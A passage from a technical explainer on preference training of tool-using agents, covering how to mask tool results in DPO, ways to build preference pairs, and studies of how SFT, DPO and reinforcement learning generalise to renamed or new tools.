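The DPO loss sums only over tokens the model wrote. A trajectory's probability also includes the probability of each tool result, but that is the same under the policy and the reference model, so it cancels in the ratio.

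In practice, the probability of the tool results drops out of the DPO loss only if the developer removes it. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a file, including those the booking system produced. Without a mask, DPO trains the model to assign higher probability to the results in successful runs and lower probability to those in failed runs, even though the model doesn't control what the database returns. Developers can prevent this by leaving tool results and user messages in the context but excluding their tokens from the log-probabilities of both the policy and the reference model.

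Xiong and colleagues tested this on models that solve math problems by writing Python. Both versions of DPO used several rounds of new attempts. The table gives accuracy averaged over the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks.

| Starting model | After SFT | DPO without the mask | DPO with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 61.8% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 61.9% | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
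| Gemma-2 9B | 67.6% | 69.2% | 70.4% |

The mask raised scores by 1.2 to 2.4 points in every case. Bad code sometimes produced long, garbled output, and Xiong and colleagues think that learning to predict such text was a large part of why models trained without the mask scored lower.

### When tools or users are unpredictable

Suppose the refund tool times out in 10% of calls. The history has a value of 0.9 after a normal result and 0.3 after a timeout, so the average is 0.84. If one trajectory in a pair gets a normal result and the other a timeout, their luck terms are +0.06 and −0.54. The plain loss has no term for this difference of 0.6, so the difference counts as an effect of what the model wrote. With β at 0.1, that adds 6 to the target gap in log-ratios, a factor of about 400 in relative probability.

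If both trajectories make the same refund call after the same history, DPO doesn't penalize the call, because its log-ratio cancels in the loss. DPO instead lowers the probability of what the agent did after the timeout in the rejected trajectory, even if it sensibly tried again.

DPO can also learn the wrong choice no matter how many pairs it trains on. Suppose rebooking a customer directly always scores 0.6, while asking the airline for a waiver has a 55% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Rebooking has the higher average score, 0.6 against 0.55. But if the team marks the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair as chosen, the waiver will be chosen in 55% of the pairs that compare the two, and DPO will favour it. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would favour rebooking because it maximises the average score.

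Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is biased in such settings, such as conversations with a person or another language model. They propose training a value network, estimating the luck term by sampling, and including the estimate in the loss as a margin. They leave this for future work and note that it would blur the line between DPO and reinforcement learning. It would also remove much of DPO's simplicity.

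Shi, Yuan and colleagues propose a different loss, DMPO. They replace the KL penalty on each turn's choice with one on the occupancy measure, the discounted share of its time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. One normalising constant then serves every state. A longer trajectory still contains more copies of that constant, so they also normalise for length. The resulting loss is the masked one with a weight on each turn:

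φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

Here t counts turns from zero, T is the trajectory's length and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and ten turns, the weight is 1 for the first turn, 0.37 for the sixth and 0.06 for the last.

They acknowledge that in general the loss only approximates the intended objective. They also expect the new constraint to steer an agent back to the expert's path after a mistake, but their definition of a state includes the full history, so an agent that has made a wrong call can never return to a state the expert visited. The discount is easier to defend as a way to ignore noise late in failed runs. For a support agent, though, it also gives less weight to the refund call, which usually comes near the end.

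### Four ways to build the pairs

A team with a working copy of its tools can build pairs in several ways.

| Pairs compare | Credit assignment | Pairs needed | Histories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful and a failed trajectory | One label covers every action | Thousands or more | Whole episodes, but what follows a mistake is mostly in the rejected half |
| Two actions after one history | Exact, if the label is reliable | Many, but one trajectory supplies several | Only the histories the team selects |
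| The actions where two trajectories first differ | One action, assumed to have decided the outcome | Possibly hundreds | The agent's own histories up to the split, on tasks it sometimes solves |
| Fresh attempts by the current policy | Depends on how the team pairs them | A new batch every round | Whatever the policy now reaches, including its own mistakes |

Fresh attempts are a source of data, and a team can combine them with any of the other three.

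When DPO compares whole trajectories, a failed run with one wrong action out of 20 lowers the probability of all 20. The probabilities of the 19 good actions recover only if those actions appear about as often in chosen trajectories, so this approach needs many pairs. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues give some evidence that averaging over many pairs can isolate the errors. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between whole summaries, then inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary. The implicit reward of individual tokens dropped at the two errors and barely changed elsewhere. But this was an illustration with a few examples, and a summary is much shorter than an agent's episode.

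Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version, ETO, in *Trial and Error*. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert trajectories for three simulated tasks. The agent then tried each training task once, and whenever its score differed from the expert's, the two trajectories became a pair. Each environment had between 1,483 and 3,321 training tasks, so a round could yield at most that many pairs. They masked tool results and ran one or two rounds. The table gives average scores out of 100 on task types seen in training.

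| Training | Online shopping | Science experiments | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert trajectories | 63.1 | 67.4 | 60.0 |
| SFT with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 62.9 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 22.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 68.6 |

ETO did best on all three, and it beat imitating successes, which suggests that the agent learned something from the failed runs. PPO's collapse on household chores is weaker evidence against online training, because Song, Yin and colleagues attribute it to unstable optimisation and a reward that is always either 0 or 1. The coding experiments described earlier also showed how much PPO depends on tuning.

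DMPO brought small gains over plain DPO on the same tasks. When the rejected examples were failed runs full of repeated or meaningless actions, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.5 points, but did worse on familiar household chores with both models tested. Removing those noisy runs helped more than changing the loss, raising DMPO's scores by an average of 5% on shopping and 11% on science experiments. With the cleaner data, Shi, Yuan and colleagues report 72.4 for DMPO on familiar science tasks and 68.5 for ETO, but Song, Yin and colleagues had reported 73.8 for ETO with the same base model. A team would do better to spend its time choosing informative failures than choosing between these losses.

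When step-level DPO compares two actions that follow the same history, V(sₕ) is the same for both and cancels. The difference between their log-ratios then depends only on Q, which averages over tool results. Step-level DPO is therefore sound even when tool results are unpredictable, as long as the label reflects which action does better on average.

To get such a label, a team can run many continuations from each action and compare success rates, but telling 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 continuations of each. A team can skip these runs by assuming that an expert's action is right. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) does this and pairs the expert's action with a mistake the model makes after the same history. But the histories then come from the expert, so the pairs contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

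Some methods use units longer than a single step but shorter than a whole trajectory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes SDPO, which compares key segments of a conversation, and HPL, which divides a trajectory into groups of related actions.

Two attempts at a task often begin with the same turns, which cancel in the DPO loss. A team can therefore use the shared history as the prompt and compare only the first actions that differ. This gives a step-level pair whose label is easy to get because it comes from how the two episodes ended. The label is wrong when the real mistake came later or when one episode was luckier. The method also requires at least one successful attempt at the task.

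In each round, Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 new attempts per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one. They checked the final answers and paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one, which gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. They discarded attempts in which the code failed but the model still gave the right answer, probably from memory. Over three rounds, the average accuracy of Gemma-1.1 7B rose from 61.8% to 65.3%, then 66.1%, then 67.6%. When the reference model was fixed at the SFT model instead of being updated after each round, accuracy reached only 64.0%.

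### OffSeeker: 21,000 pairs from a model's own attempts

Research agents answer hard questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code over many turns. Most of the strongest ones are trained with online reinforcement learning, but *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't always necessary.

They generated 66,000 questions and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful trajectories, most of them from stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted questions several times each, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the best two attempts with each of the worst two, which gave up to four pairs per question. The 21,000 pairs therefore cover at least about 5,000 questions. Both attempts in each pair came from the model that DPO then trained, using the same kinds of tools as in the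 tests.

The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, SFT then DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp (Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp (English) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
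| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Each agent leads on three benchmarks. The online-trained agent leads on both versions of BrowseComp, which require especially persistent searching.

Zhou and colleagues also describe OffSeeker as competitive with 30-billion-parameter systems trained online. This is true for some of them, such as WebSailor-32B, which scores 25.5 on the Chinese BrowseComp, but not for the newer WebSailor-v2, which scores 44.1. Online training raised WebSailor-v2's score by almost 16 points, from 28.3, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2.4. For another agent, DeepDive-9B, online training lowered the score from 15.7 to 15.1. The benefit of online training evidently varies a great deal between projects. Isolating it would require applying DPO and online training separately to OffSeeker's SFT model, which the comparison doesn't do.

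Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, but only to measure the cost. The searches for 50 steps cost about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. They estimate that searches cost more than $2,918 for WebExplorer's full training and more than $4,300 for DeepDive's.

OffSeeker lists its search cost as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to create its data. At the paper's price of $1 per thousand searches, 33,000 trajectories with about 11 tool calls each would cost around $360 if every call were a search, excluding discarded attempts and the attempts behind the DPO pairs. The stronger argument for the offline approach is that a team can reuse stored trajectories, while it has to pay for new searches in every online run. GPU time probably matters more than the search costs of either approach, since 50 steps took more than 1,000 GPU-hours.

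Two details of the training limit what the agent could learn from the pairs. DPO training used at most 48,000 tokens per trajectory, although the agent's accuracy kept improving as its context grew to 128,000, so the longest searches may be missing from the training data or cut short. The loss, as Zhou and colleagues write it, also covers the whole trajectory without masking tool results. If the code matches the formula, masking them might improve the scores further.

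### ToolGraph: 161 pairs from points of divergence

Tang's customer-service agent used far fewer pairs. Its benchmark, tau2-bench, has 375 tasks in four domains.

Tang first improved the agent without training it, using a network of the available tools called ToolGraph, which links any two tools that share a parameter, such as a reservation number. ToolGraph weights each link by how often one tool followed the other in 532 successful episodes. The system turns the network into the planning guide mentioned earlier. It also generates up to three candidate messages per turn and uses a scoring rule to pick one. The rule penalises repeated calls and changes made without the necessary lookup. This approach raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338.

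To build preference pairs, Tang's program compared each failed episode with successful episodes on the same task. It looked for a turn in a successful episode that concerned the same booking or customer, had the same goal, and shared at least 40% of the known facts. If the agent had acted differently there, the action from the successful episode became the chosen response and the action from the failed episode became the rejected one. If no such turn existed, the program aligned the two episodes message by message and used the first difference. A filter then dropped any pair where the benchmark's annotations showed an earlier error in the successful episode or marked the rejected action as correct. In retail, it removed 57% of the candidates.

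Matching similar turns yields more pairs than requiring identical histories, but the rejected action may come from a history that differs in more than half of the known facts. Because the prompt comes from the successful episode, an extra lookup could be the rejected response even if it was the right move in its own episode.

DPO on the 161 pairs, with the deployed prompt, raised the average to 0.355.

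| Domain | Tasks | Baseline | With ToolGraph | With ToolGraph and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| Retail | 114 | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Banking | 97 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| All four | 375 | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.355 |

Telecom did not show the gain, and its average stayed between 0.465 and 0.480 in all three configurations. The agent often used up its steps there by looking up one phone line after another. In about 95% of the episodes where it did start acting, all its actions were correct, so it mainly needed to learn when to stop looking. Tang suggests demonstrations of the move from gathering information to acting. Pairs of whole trajectories, with a short success preferred over a long failure, might also help.

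Banking barely improved either. Each pair requires both a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, and successes in banking were rare. An agent that learns from its own attempts generally gets the fewest pairs in the domains where it most needs training.

Even the overall gain from DPO is uncertain. In airline and retail together, DPO improved 40 tasks and made 25 worse, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Tang also tried 16 DPO configurations on the full benchmark and reported the best, which probably overstates the gain. Tang acknowledges that the pairs came from the same tasks as the test, so the study shows that an agent can get better at tasks it has practised, but not that 161 pairs are enough for new ones.

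The 16 configurations did produce a useful signal for choosing a checkpoint. Tang tracked the log-ratio of the chosen actions, which is positive when the trained model is more likely than the reference model to take those actions.

| Training steps | Chosen log-ratio | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall reward |
| 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking fell to 0.01 |
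| 150, with a higher learning rate and lower β | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Airline and retail collapsed |

The worst of these runs had the widest margin and the highest ranking accuracy, so a team that chose its checkpoint by either metric would have deployed it.

A threshold of zero makes sense here because the chosen actions came from the agent's own successes and Tang had not fine-tuned the model on them first. ETO does fine-tune on its chosen trajectories first, so some fall in their implicit reward is normal, as explained earlier. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also found, using summaries, that the chosen responses' implicit reward declined when SFT came before DPO and stayed above zero when it didn't. A team that fine-tunes on its chosen trajectories should therefore select checkpoints by running them on held-out tasks.

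## How trained agents cope with tools they have not seen

Tang's customer-service agent had the same tools in training and testing. Most deployed agents' tools soon change, because developers rename functions, add required arguments and connect new services. How well training carries over depends on how much the tools have changed.

Most experiments on this question compare SFT with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, not DPO with reward-model RLHF, so a team with preference pairs has to apply their results cautiously.

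### Four degrees of novelty

| What is new | Example for the travel company | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | "Issue refund" becomes "return payment" | Purpose, arguments and tasks |
| The schema | Refunds now need a reason code | The tool's purpose |
| The tool | A visa-application service | The customers and the general kind of work |
| The domain | The agent books hospital appointments | General skills, such as reading a tool's description |

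*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, sorts training methods by whether researchers tested them on unseen tasks, tools or environments. A renamed tool and a tool with a new function could both count as unseen, although the renamed one is usually much easier to handle.

New tools also vary in how closely they resemble old ones. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) measures this by using an embedding model to turn each tool's documentation into a list of numbers, then taking dot products between the lists. The travel company could do the same with its visa tool before training anything. High similarity to the booking tools would be mildly reassuring, though similar documentation doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

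### DPO with varied names and formats

Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO, which pairs an expert's action with the model's own mistake after the same history, also prepares the model for renamed tools and new formats. Training starts with SFT on expert trajectories. In each later round, the current model proposes four actions at each expert history. A program discards proposals that it cannot parse or that amount to the same decision as the expert's, and the most probable remaining one becomes the rejected response. Training never executes the proposed actions, so it needs no working environment.

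The training loss adds half of the ordinary SFT loss to the DPO loss, which keeps the expert's action from losing probability. It also divides β by the square root of the longer action's length in tokens to stop long actions from dominating. With β at 0.008, a pair whose longer action has 64 tokens gets an effective β of 0.001.

The two actions in a pair may differ in format as well as in the decision they express, so DPO could learn to prefer the format. To prevent this, Chen and Yuille show the model each pair in one of four versions: the original, one with a different call format, one with renamed tools, and one with both changes. In a retail task, for example, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip` in the tool list and both actions. They also add an earlier mistake and its correction to some histories.

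They tested the method on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, with the original tools and with versions altered in ways that don't change the right decision. The table shows the results for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with parts of the method removed.

| Training | Original tools | Altered tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| No SFT before DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No SFT term during DPO | 72.5% | 68.2% |
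| No varied names or formats | 88.5% | 75.3% |
| No inserted mistakes | 89.2% | 78.5% |
| Neither of these variations | 88.0% | 76.6% |

Without the initial SFT, the model's outputs drifted so far from the required format that the parser rejected all of them. Varying the names, formats and histories barely affected accuracy on the original tools but added about 9 points on the altered ones, so a team that tested only on its current tools would hardly notice the benefit.

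Two of the nine alterations, new tool names and new formats, resemble the variations used in training. The other seven are unfamiliar and include renamed argument fields, shortened descriptions and extra tools irrelevant to the task. The model scored 89.6% on the two familiar kinds and 86.9% on the seven unfamiliar ones. Adding five irrelevant tools reduced accuracy the most, but it was still 84.5%.

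Chen and Yuille take the small gap between 89.6% and 86.9% as a sign that the method generalises beyond the variations it trained on. The method's high accuracy on unfamiliar alterations is better evidence of this, because ordinary SFT, which trained on no variations, had an even smaller gap, scoring 53.2% and 52.3%.

It is less clear how much of that accuracy comes from DPO. SFT with the same varied formats scores 81.1% on altered tools in the paper's main comparison but about 61% in its breakdown by alteration, so DPO adds roughly 4 points in the first and 26 in the second. These results also come from the middle of three difficulty levels, and only the hardest replaces tool names with meaningless codes.

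To test transfer to different tools, researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use conversations, and evaluated it on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The benchmark's Live part uses functions and queries contributed by users.

| Training | Non-Live | Live |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 82.7% | 56.1% |
| SFT | 81.9% | 51.5% |
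| Agentic-DPO | 84.2% | 57.2% |

On the Live part, Agentic-DPO scored 5.6 points higher than SFT but only 1.1 points higher than the original model. Most of its advantage over SFT came from avoiding the drop in score that SFT caused.

Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, covers larger changes, with separate tests for new tasks, new sites and new domains. Averaged over the three tests, the 9-billion-parameter model got 64.4% of steps correct with Agentic-DPO, 56.8% with ETO (DPO on whole trajectories) and 45.6% with SFT. These averages don't show whether Agentic-DPO's advantage shrinks as the novelty grows.

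### Imitation and reinforcement learning when tools change

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time in a small simulated world. The agent had 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing and their phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO reward weighted a correct final answer at 0.8 and the right format at 0.2. They replaced place names and phone numbers with random strings and used separate databases for training and testing, so the model couldn't answer from memory.

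Lv and colleagues' tests have four tiers. Perception covers the wording of requests, call formats and tool names. Interaction covers errors and other unexpected results from tools, and reasoning covers changed rules or dependencies. The last tier, internalisation, covers transfer to a new domain and whether the agent admits that a task is impossible. Both agents rarely admitted this. The table gives the final models' accuracy on some of the tests. Where Lv and colleagues altered three tools in separate runs, it gives the average.

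| Change at test time | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Different keyword for the arguments in a call | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| A tool renamed with synonyms | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| A tool renamed with random characters | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar name kept, but its job moved to another tool | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| A tool's reply names its replacement | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Request buried in irrelevant text | 75.2% | 61.0% |
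| Dependencies between tools reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Medical setting | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The SFT model relied heavily on tool names. When the names were meaningless, it lost 17 points and the GRPO model lost about 5, even though both still had descriptions of what the tools did. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method trains on. In SFT's clean demonstrations, a name always goes with the same function and every call succeeds, so SFT does little to teach the model to read descriptions or results closely. In GRPO, the model gets less reward when it ignores them.

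Both models did badly when a familiar tool kept its name but its function changed. For the travel company, this suggests that reusing an old tool name for a new purpose is riskier than choosing an unfamiliar name.

GRPO wasn't more robust than SFT to every change. Wordy requests lowered its accuracy by 30 points and SFT's by only 7. Reversing the dependencies, so that the agent had to look things up in the opposite order, cut both models' accuracy by about half. The near tie on that test may also depend on when training stopped, since the SFT model scored only 15.1% after 600 steps and 39.7% after 800.

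In the medical test, GRPO kept 96% of its original accuracy and SFT kept 72%. This is impressive, but each of the 12 original tools has a direct medical counterpart. For example, a tool that finds a place by its phone number becomes one that finds a clinic by its hotline. The steps needed to solve a problem stay the same, so the test is closer to renaming everything at once than to moving the agent into a field where it would have to learn new procedures.

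### New tools and new datasets

A larger study from the company Dialpad is less favourable to reinforcement learning. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public tool-use datasets and on a mixture of them. They used SFT, GRPO, or SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. The GRPO reward checked the output's format, the tool's name and the arguments against a known answer.

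When training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in 2 and the sequence in 1. When the datasets differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings, SFT in 19 and the sequence in 6. Across those 54 settings, GRPO outscored SFT by less than 1 point on average.

However, 18 of the 54 settings use models trained on the mixture, which includes examples from the test dataset's own training set. In the 36 settings where the test dataset was new, GRPO scored highest in 25, SFT in 8 and the sequence in 2, and one was a tie. Average accuracy in those settings was 47.3% for GRPO and 45.9% for SFT. The models scored 47.9% before this training, so on average neither method improved tool use on a new dataset.

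Individual results differed widely from these averages, in both directions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Glaive, a dataset of mostly ordinary conversation, scored 72.8% on the xLAM dataset after GRPO and 43.5% after SFT. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained on ToolACE scored 41.4% on xLAM after GRPO and 75.5% after SFT. The untrained version scored 76.6%, so a team that chose GRPO for its better average transfer would have lost 35 points. Mixing the datasets was safer. After SFT on the mixture, models averaged 82.5% on xLAM and came within 1 to 5 points of the best specialist on every dataset.

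Lv and colleagues found GRPO well ahead even with unchanged tools, whereas Laskar and colleagues found SFT ahead on familiar data. The type of SFT may explain part of the difference. Lv and colleagues updated every weight in the model. Laskar and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They also tried full SFT on the 4-billion-parameter model:

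| Dataset, used for training and testing | LoRA SFT | Full SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 88.0% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| ToolACE | 30.4% | 22.8% | 25.5% |
| Glaive | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.1% |

On all three datasets, GRPO beats full SFT but loses to SFT with LoRA, so whether reinforcement learning beats SFT can depend on how the researchers ran SFT. The tasks also differ. Lv and colleagues' agent often needs several calls to reach an answer, while Laskar and colleagues compare the model's next calls with a known answer and never run them. Laskar and colleagues also test only one family of models and give GRPO more computing power per example.

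*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) held out individual tools more deliberately, and one of its two test splits had minimal tool overlap with the training data. It studied models that choose the right tool but fill in its arguments in the wrong language, such as ordering food in English for a customer who wrote in Spanish. SFT fixed much of the problem and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Reinforcement learning brought small gains, which were clearest on the unfamiliar tools. Unusually for these studies, part of the reward came from a language model that judged whether each argument was in the right language.

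New tools can be much less of an obstacle when an agent has many to choose from. *AutoTool* (2025) describes a system that trains an agent to select tools as it reasons. Of its 1,346 tools, 886 did not appear in training. Restricting the agent to those 886 lowered accuracy by less than 2% on competition mathematics and on questions that require several documents. But a pool of that size probably contains close substitutes for many of the tools seen in training. The travel company will have only one tool for visa applications and no substitute for it.

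Trying out a tool before using it may help an agent more when the tool is unlike those it already knows. ToolMaster, the system in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, trains an agent to do this. Its gains were larger on problems that needed at least one tool with unfamiliar documentation. A version trained only on correct trajectories favoured tools similar to those it knew, even when it didn't need them.

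### How training in one domain affects others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) examined much larger changes by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO in one simulated environment and testing it in others. The environments were WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (laboratory tasks) and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to targets on a grid. The model's success rate rose sharply in the training environment but usually fell in the others.

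One of the two starting models had received 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The other had also gone through SFT on trajectories from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning in a different environment, with the relative change in brackets.

| RL training → test | Without the SFT stage | With the SFT stage |
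|---|---|---|
| Sokoban → WebShop | 34.4% → 15.0% (−56.4%) | 38.3% → 34.0% (−11.2%) |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | 25.8% → 10.8% (−58.1%) | 21.9% → 17.0% (−22.4%) |
| WebShop → Sokoban | 12.5% → 12.8% (+2.4%) | 14.1% → 9.0% (−36.2%) |
| ALFWorld → Sokoban | 12.5% → 14.0% (+12.0%) | 14.1% → 9.8% (−30.5%) |

SFT protected performance in the environments it covered but left Sokoban, which it omitted, more vulnerable. The fall on Sokoban was only 5 percentage points, or 36.2% in relative terms. The 56.4% fall on WebShop involves a skill the model had only recently acquired. Its success rate had risen from almost zero to 34.4% in 20 steps of reinforcement learning, and a skill learned that quickly may be unusually easy to lose.

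The SFT data for WebShop and ALFWorld came from the model's own attempts, including failed ones, so just showing the model how an environment behaves may be enough to protect its performance there. For the travel company, this would mean including ordinary booking conversations in SFT before any reinforcement learning on refunds, even if nobody has checked that the conversations went well.

Liu and colleagues found that training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles preserved other abilities better than training on ALFWorld's household chores, even though the chores are more realistic. They propose that transfer depends on how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task requires. They tested only four environments and describe this evidence as indicative.

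They tested the first part of the idea by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the observations in half of the training episodes. Combined success in the other environments rose by 6% to 33%, judging by the success rates they report. This precaution takes little effort and might also have helped Lv and colleagues' GRPO agent, which struggled with requests embedded in irrelevant text.

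### Whether better demonstrations close the gap

Results like these have led many researchers to say that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that poor training data causes much of the difference. They trained models on Sokoban with the four moves always named up, down, left and right, then tested them with numbers, letters or symbols instead. Success under the new names rose briefly during training and then fell almost to zero.

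The models could still solve the puzzle, but they kept answering with the old words for the moves even when the prompt asked for numbers. To confirm this, Lin, Sang and colleagues built a version that asked for numbers but accepted only the old words, and the models solved it about as often as the ordinary puzzle. The names of the moves had never varied during training, so nothing in training required the models to use that part of the prompt.

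Replacing the four names with random words in every training example, and defining those words in the prompt, markedly raised success under unfamiliar names, with little change on the original task. This varies the names more than Agentic-DPO does, which gives each tool only two. The travel company could easily randomize its tool names in the same way, as long as it makes matching changes to the tool list, the history and both responses in each preference pair.

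Varied names did not prepare the models for harder puzzles with larger grids or more boxes. Lin, Sang and colleagues therefore added demonstrations with written reasoning, and the combination matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

Lv and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own agent. They replaced 30% of the SFT data with altered trajectories that contained tool errors, impossible tasks and reworded tool descriptions. In one test, the ticket-price tool kept its name but no longer did its original task. Ordinary SFT lost 50% of its accuracy in this test, GRPO lost 30%, and SFT with the altered data lost only 4%. But GRPO did not train on the altered data and might also have improved if it had. They also report that the altered data greatly reduces the loss when dependencies between tools are reversed. However, the ordinary SFT figures in that comparison are identical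 to those for the medical setting, so the reported improvement is probably for the change of domain instead.

Another possible source of the gap is the amount of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that GRPO trains on several responses to each prompt, while SFT usually trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct response per prompt did worse. SFT came close when it had as many correct responses as GRPO had generated, about 39,000. It caught up when they added about 98,000 incorrect responses to match GRPO's total. Incorrect responses may help because they often contain some correct steps.

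With a better mixture of responses, SFT overtook GRPO, but 90% of the responses in the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Lin, Sang and colleagues also took their written reasoning from such a model. These experiments show that SFT can transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but a team without an RL-trained model to copy may not get the same results. The random-names result did not rely on such a model, because its Sokoban demonstrations came from an ordinary search program.

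Varied training data seems to remove most of SFT's disadvantage on renamed tools and changed schemas, with little downside. There is less evidence that this holds for tools that do something new, since Hou and colleagues tested reasoning without tools, and Lin, Sang and colleagues changed only the names and difficulty of puzzles.

### What carries over to preference training

None of these studies directly compares DPO with reward-model RLHF by training agents with each method on the same preference pairs and testing them on tools absent from those pairs. Other studies may have done so.

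Chen and Yuille's experiments come closest. They compared two forms of DPO with GRPO on the altered versions of StableToolBench:

| Model size | ETO | Agentic-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 81.3% | 85.5% | 79.8% |
| 4 billion | 85.1% | 89.4% | 82.1% |
| 9 billion | 91.1% | 92.0% | 84.9% |

Both forms of DPO scored higher than GRPO at every size. However, the smaller GRPO models' scores varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, which is more than ETO's lead over them. GRPO's reward was based on correctness, not a learned score. All four attempts in a group often received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from that group. A reward model would usually score the four attempts differently, but some of those differences could be wrong when a tool has been altered.

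Fresh attempts may matter more in longer tasks. On τ-bench retail, where the agent talks to a simulated customer over many turns, GRPO and Agentic-DPO scored about the same with unaltered tools, at 40.0% and 41.4% for the largest model, while ETO scored 20.9% and its results varied very widely between runs. Each GRPO training step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, and each Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long.

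There is also some evidence that a separate reward model copes well with new wording. Xia and colleagues reworded the instructions for ALFWorld in five ways. Agent-FLAN, an agent fine-tuned on the original version, completed 67.2% of tasks with the original wording and only 1.5% with the worst rewording. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model without fine-tuning, using an explicit reward model to choose among five attempts, completed 54.5% with the original wording and at least 48.5% with each rewording. The reward model had also trained on ALFWorld tasks, so fine-tuning a reward model evidently did less harm than fine-tuning a policy. But Xia and colleagues did not test the Llama model without the reward model on the reworded tasks, and it may have been just as steady alone.

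The advice about varied names should apply to DPO as well as SFT. If every chosen response in the travel company's pairs uses the same name for the refund tool, DPO can raise the probability of that name without making the model better at reading the tool list. Reward models probably need the same variation, because they could also learn to score a familiar name highly.

The advantage of reinforcement learning is harder to carry over to the travel company. In these experiments, the researchers trained the policy on the old tools with a reliable reward, then tested it on new ones. The company's learned reward would be less reliable. But once the visa-application tool exists, the company can include it in reinforcement learning, whereas the researchers had to keep the new tools out of training to test how the policy handled unseen tools.

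## When the reward does not fit the deployment either

The travel company can include its visa-application tool in reinforcement learning, but the reward model was trained only on the old pairs, none of which shows what a good visa application looks like. Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring responses, some of which score highly only because of errors in the reward model.

### How over-optimisation develops

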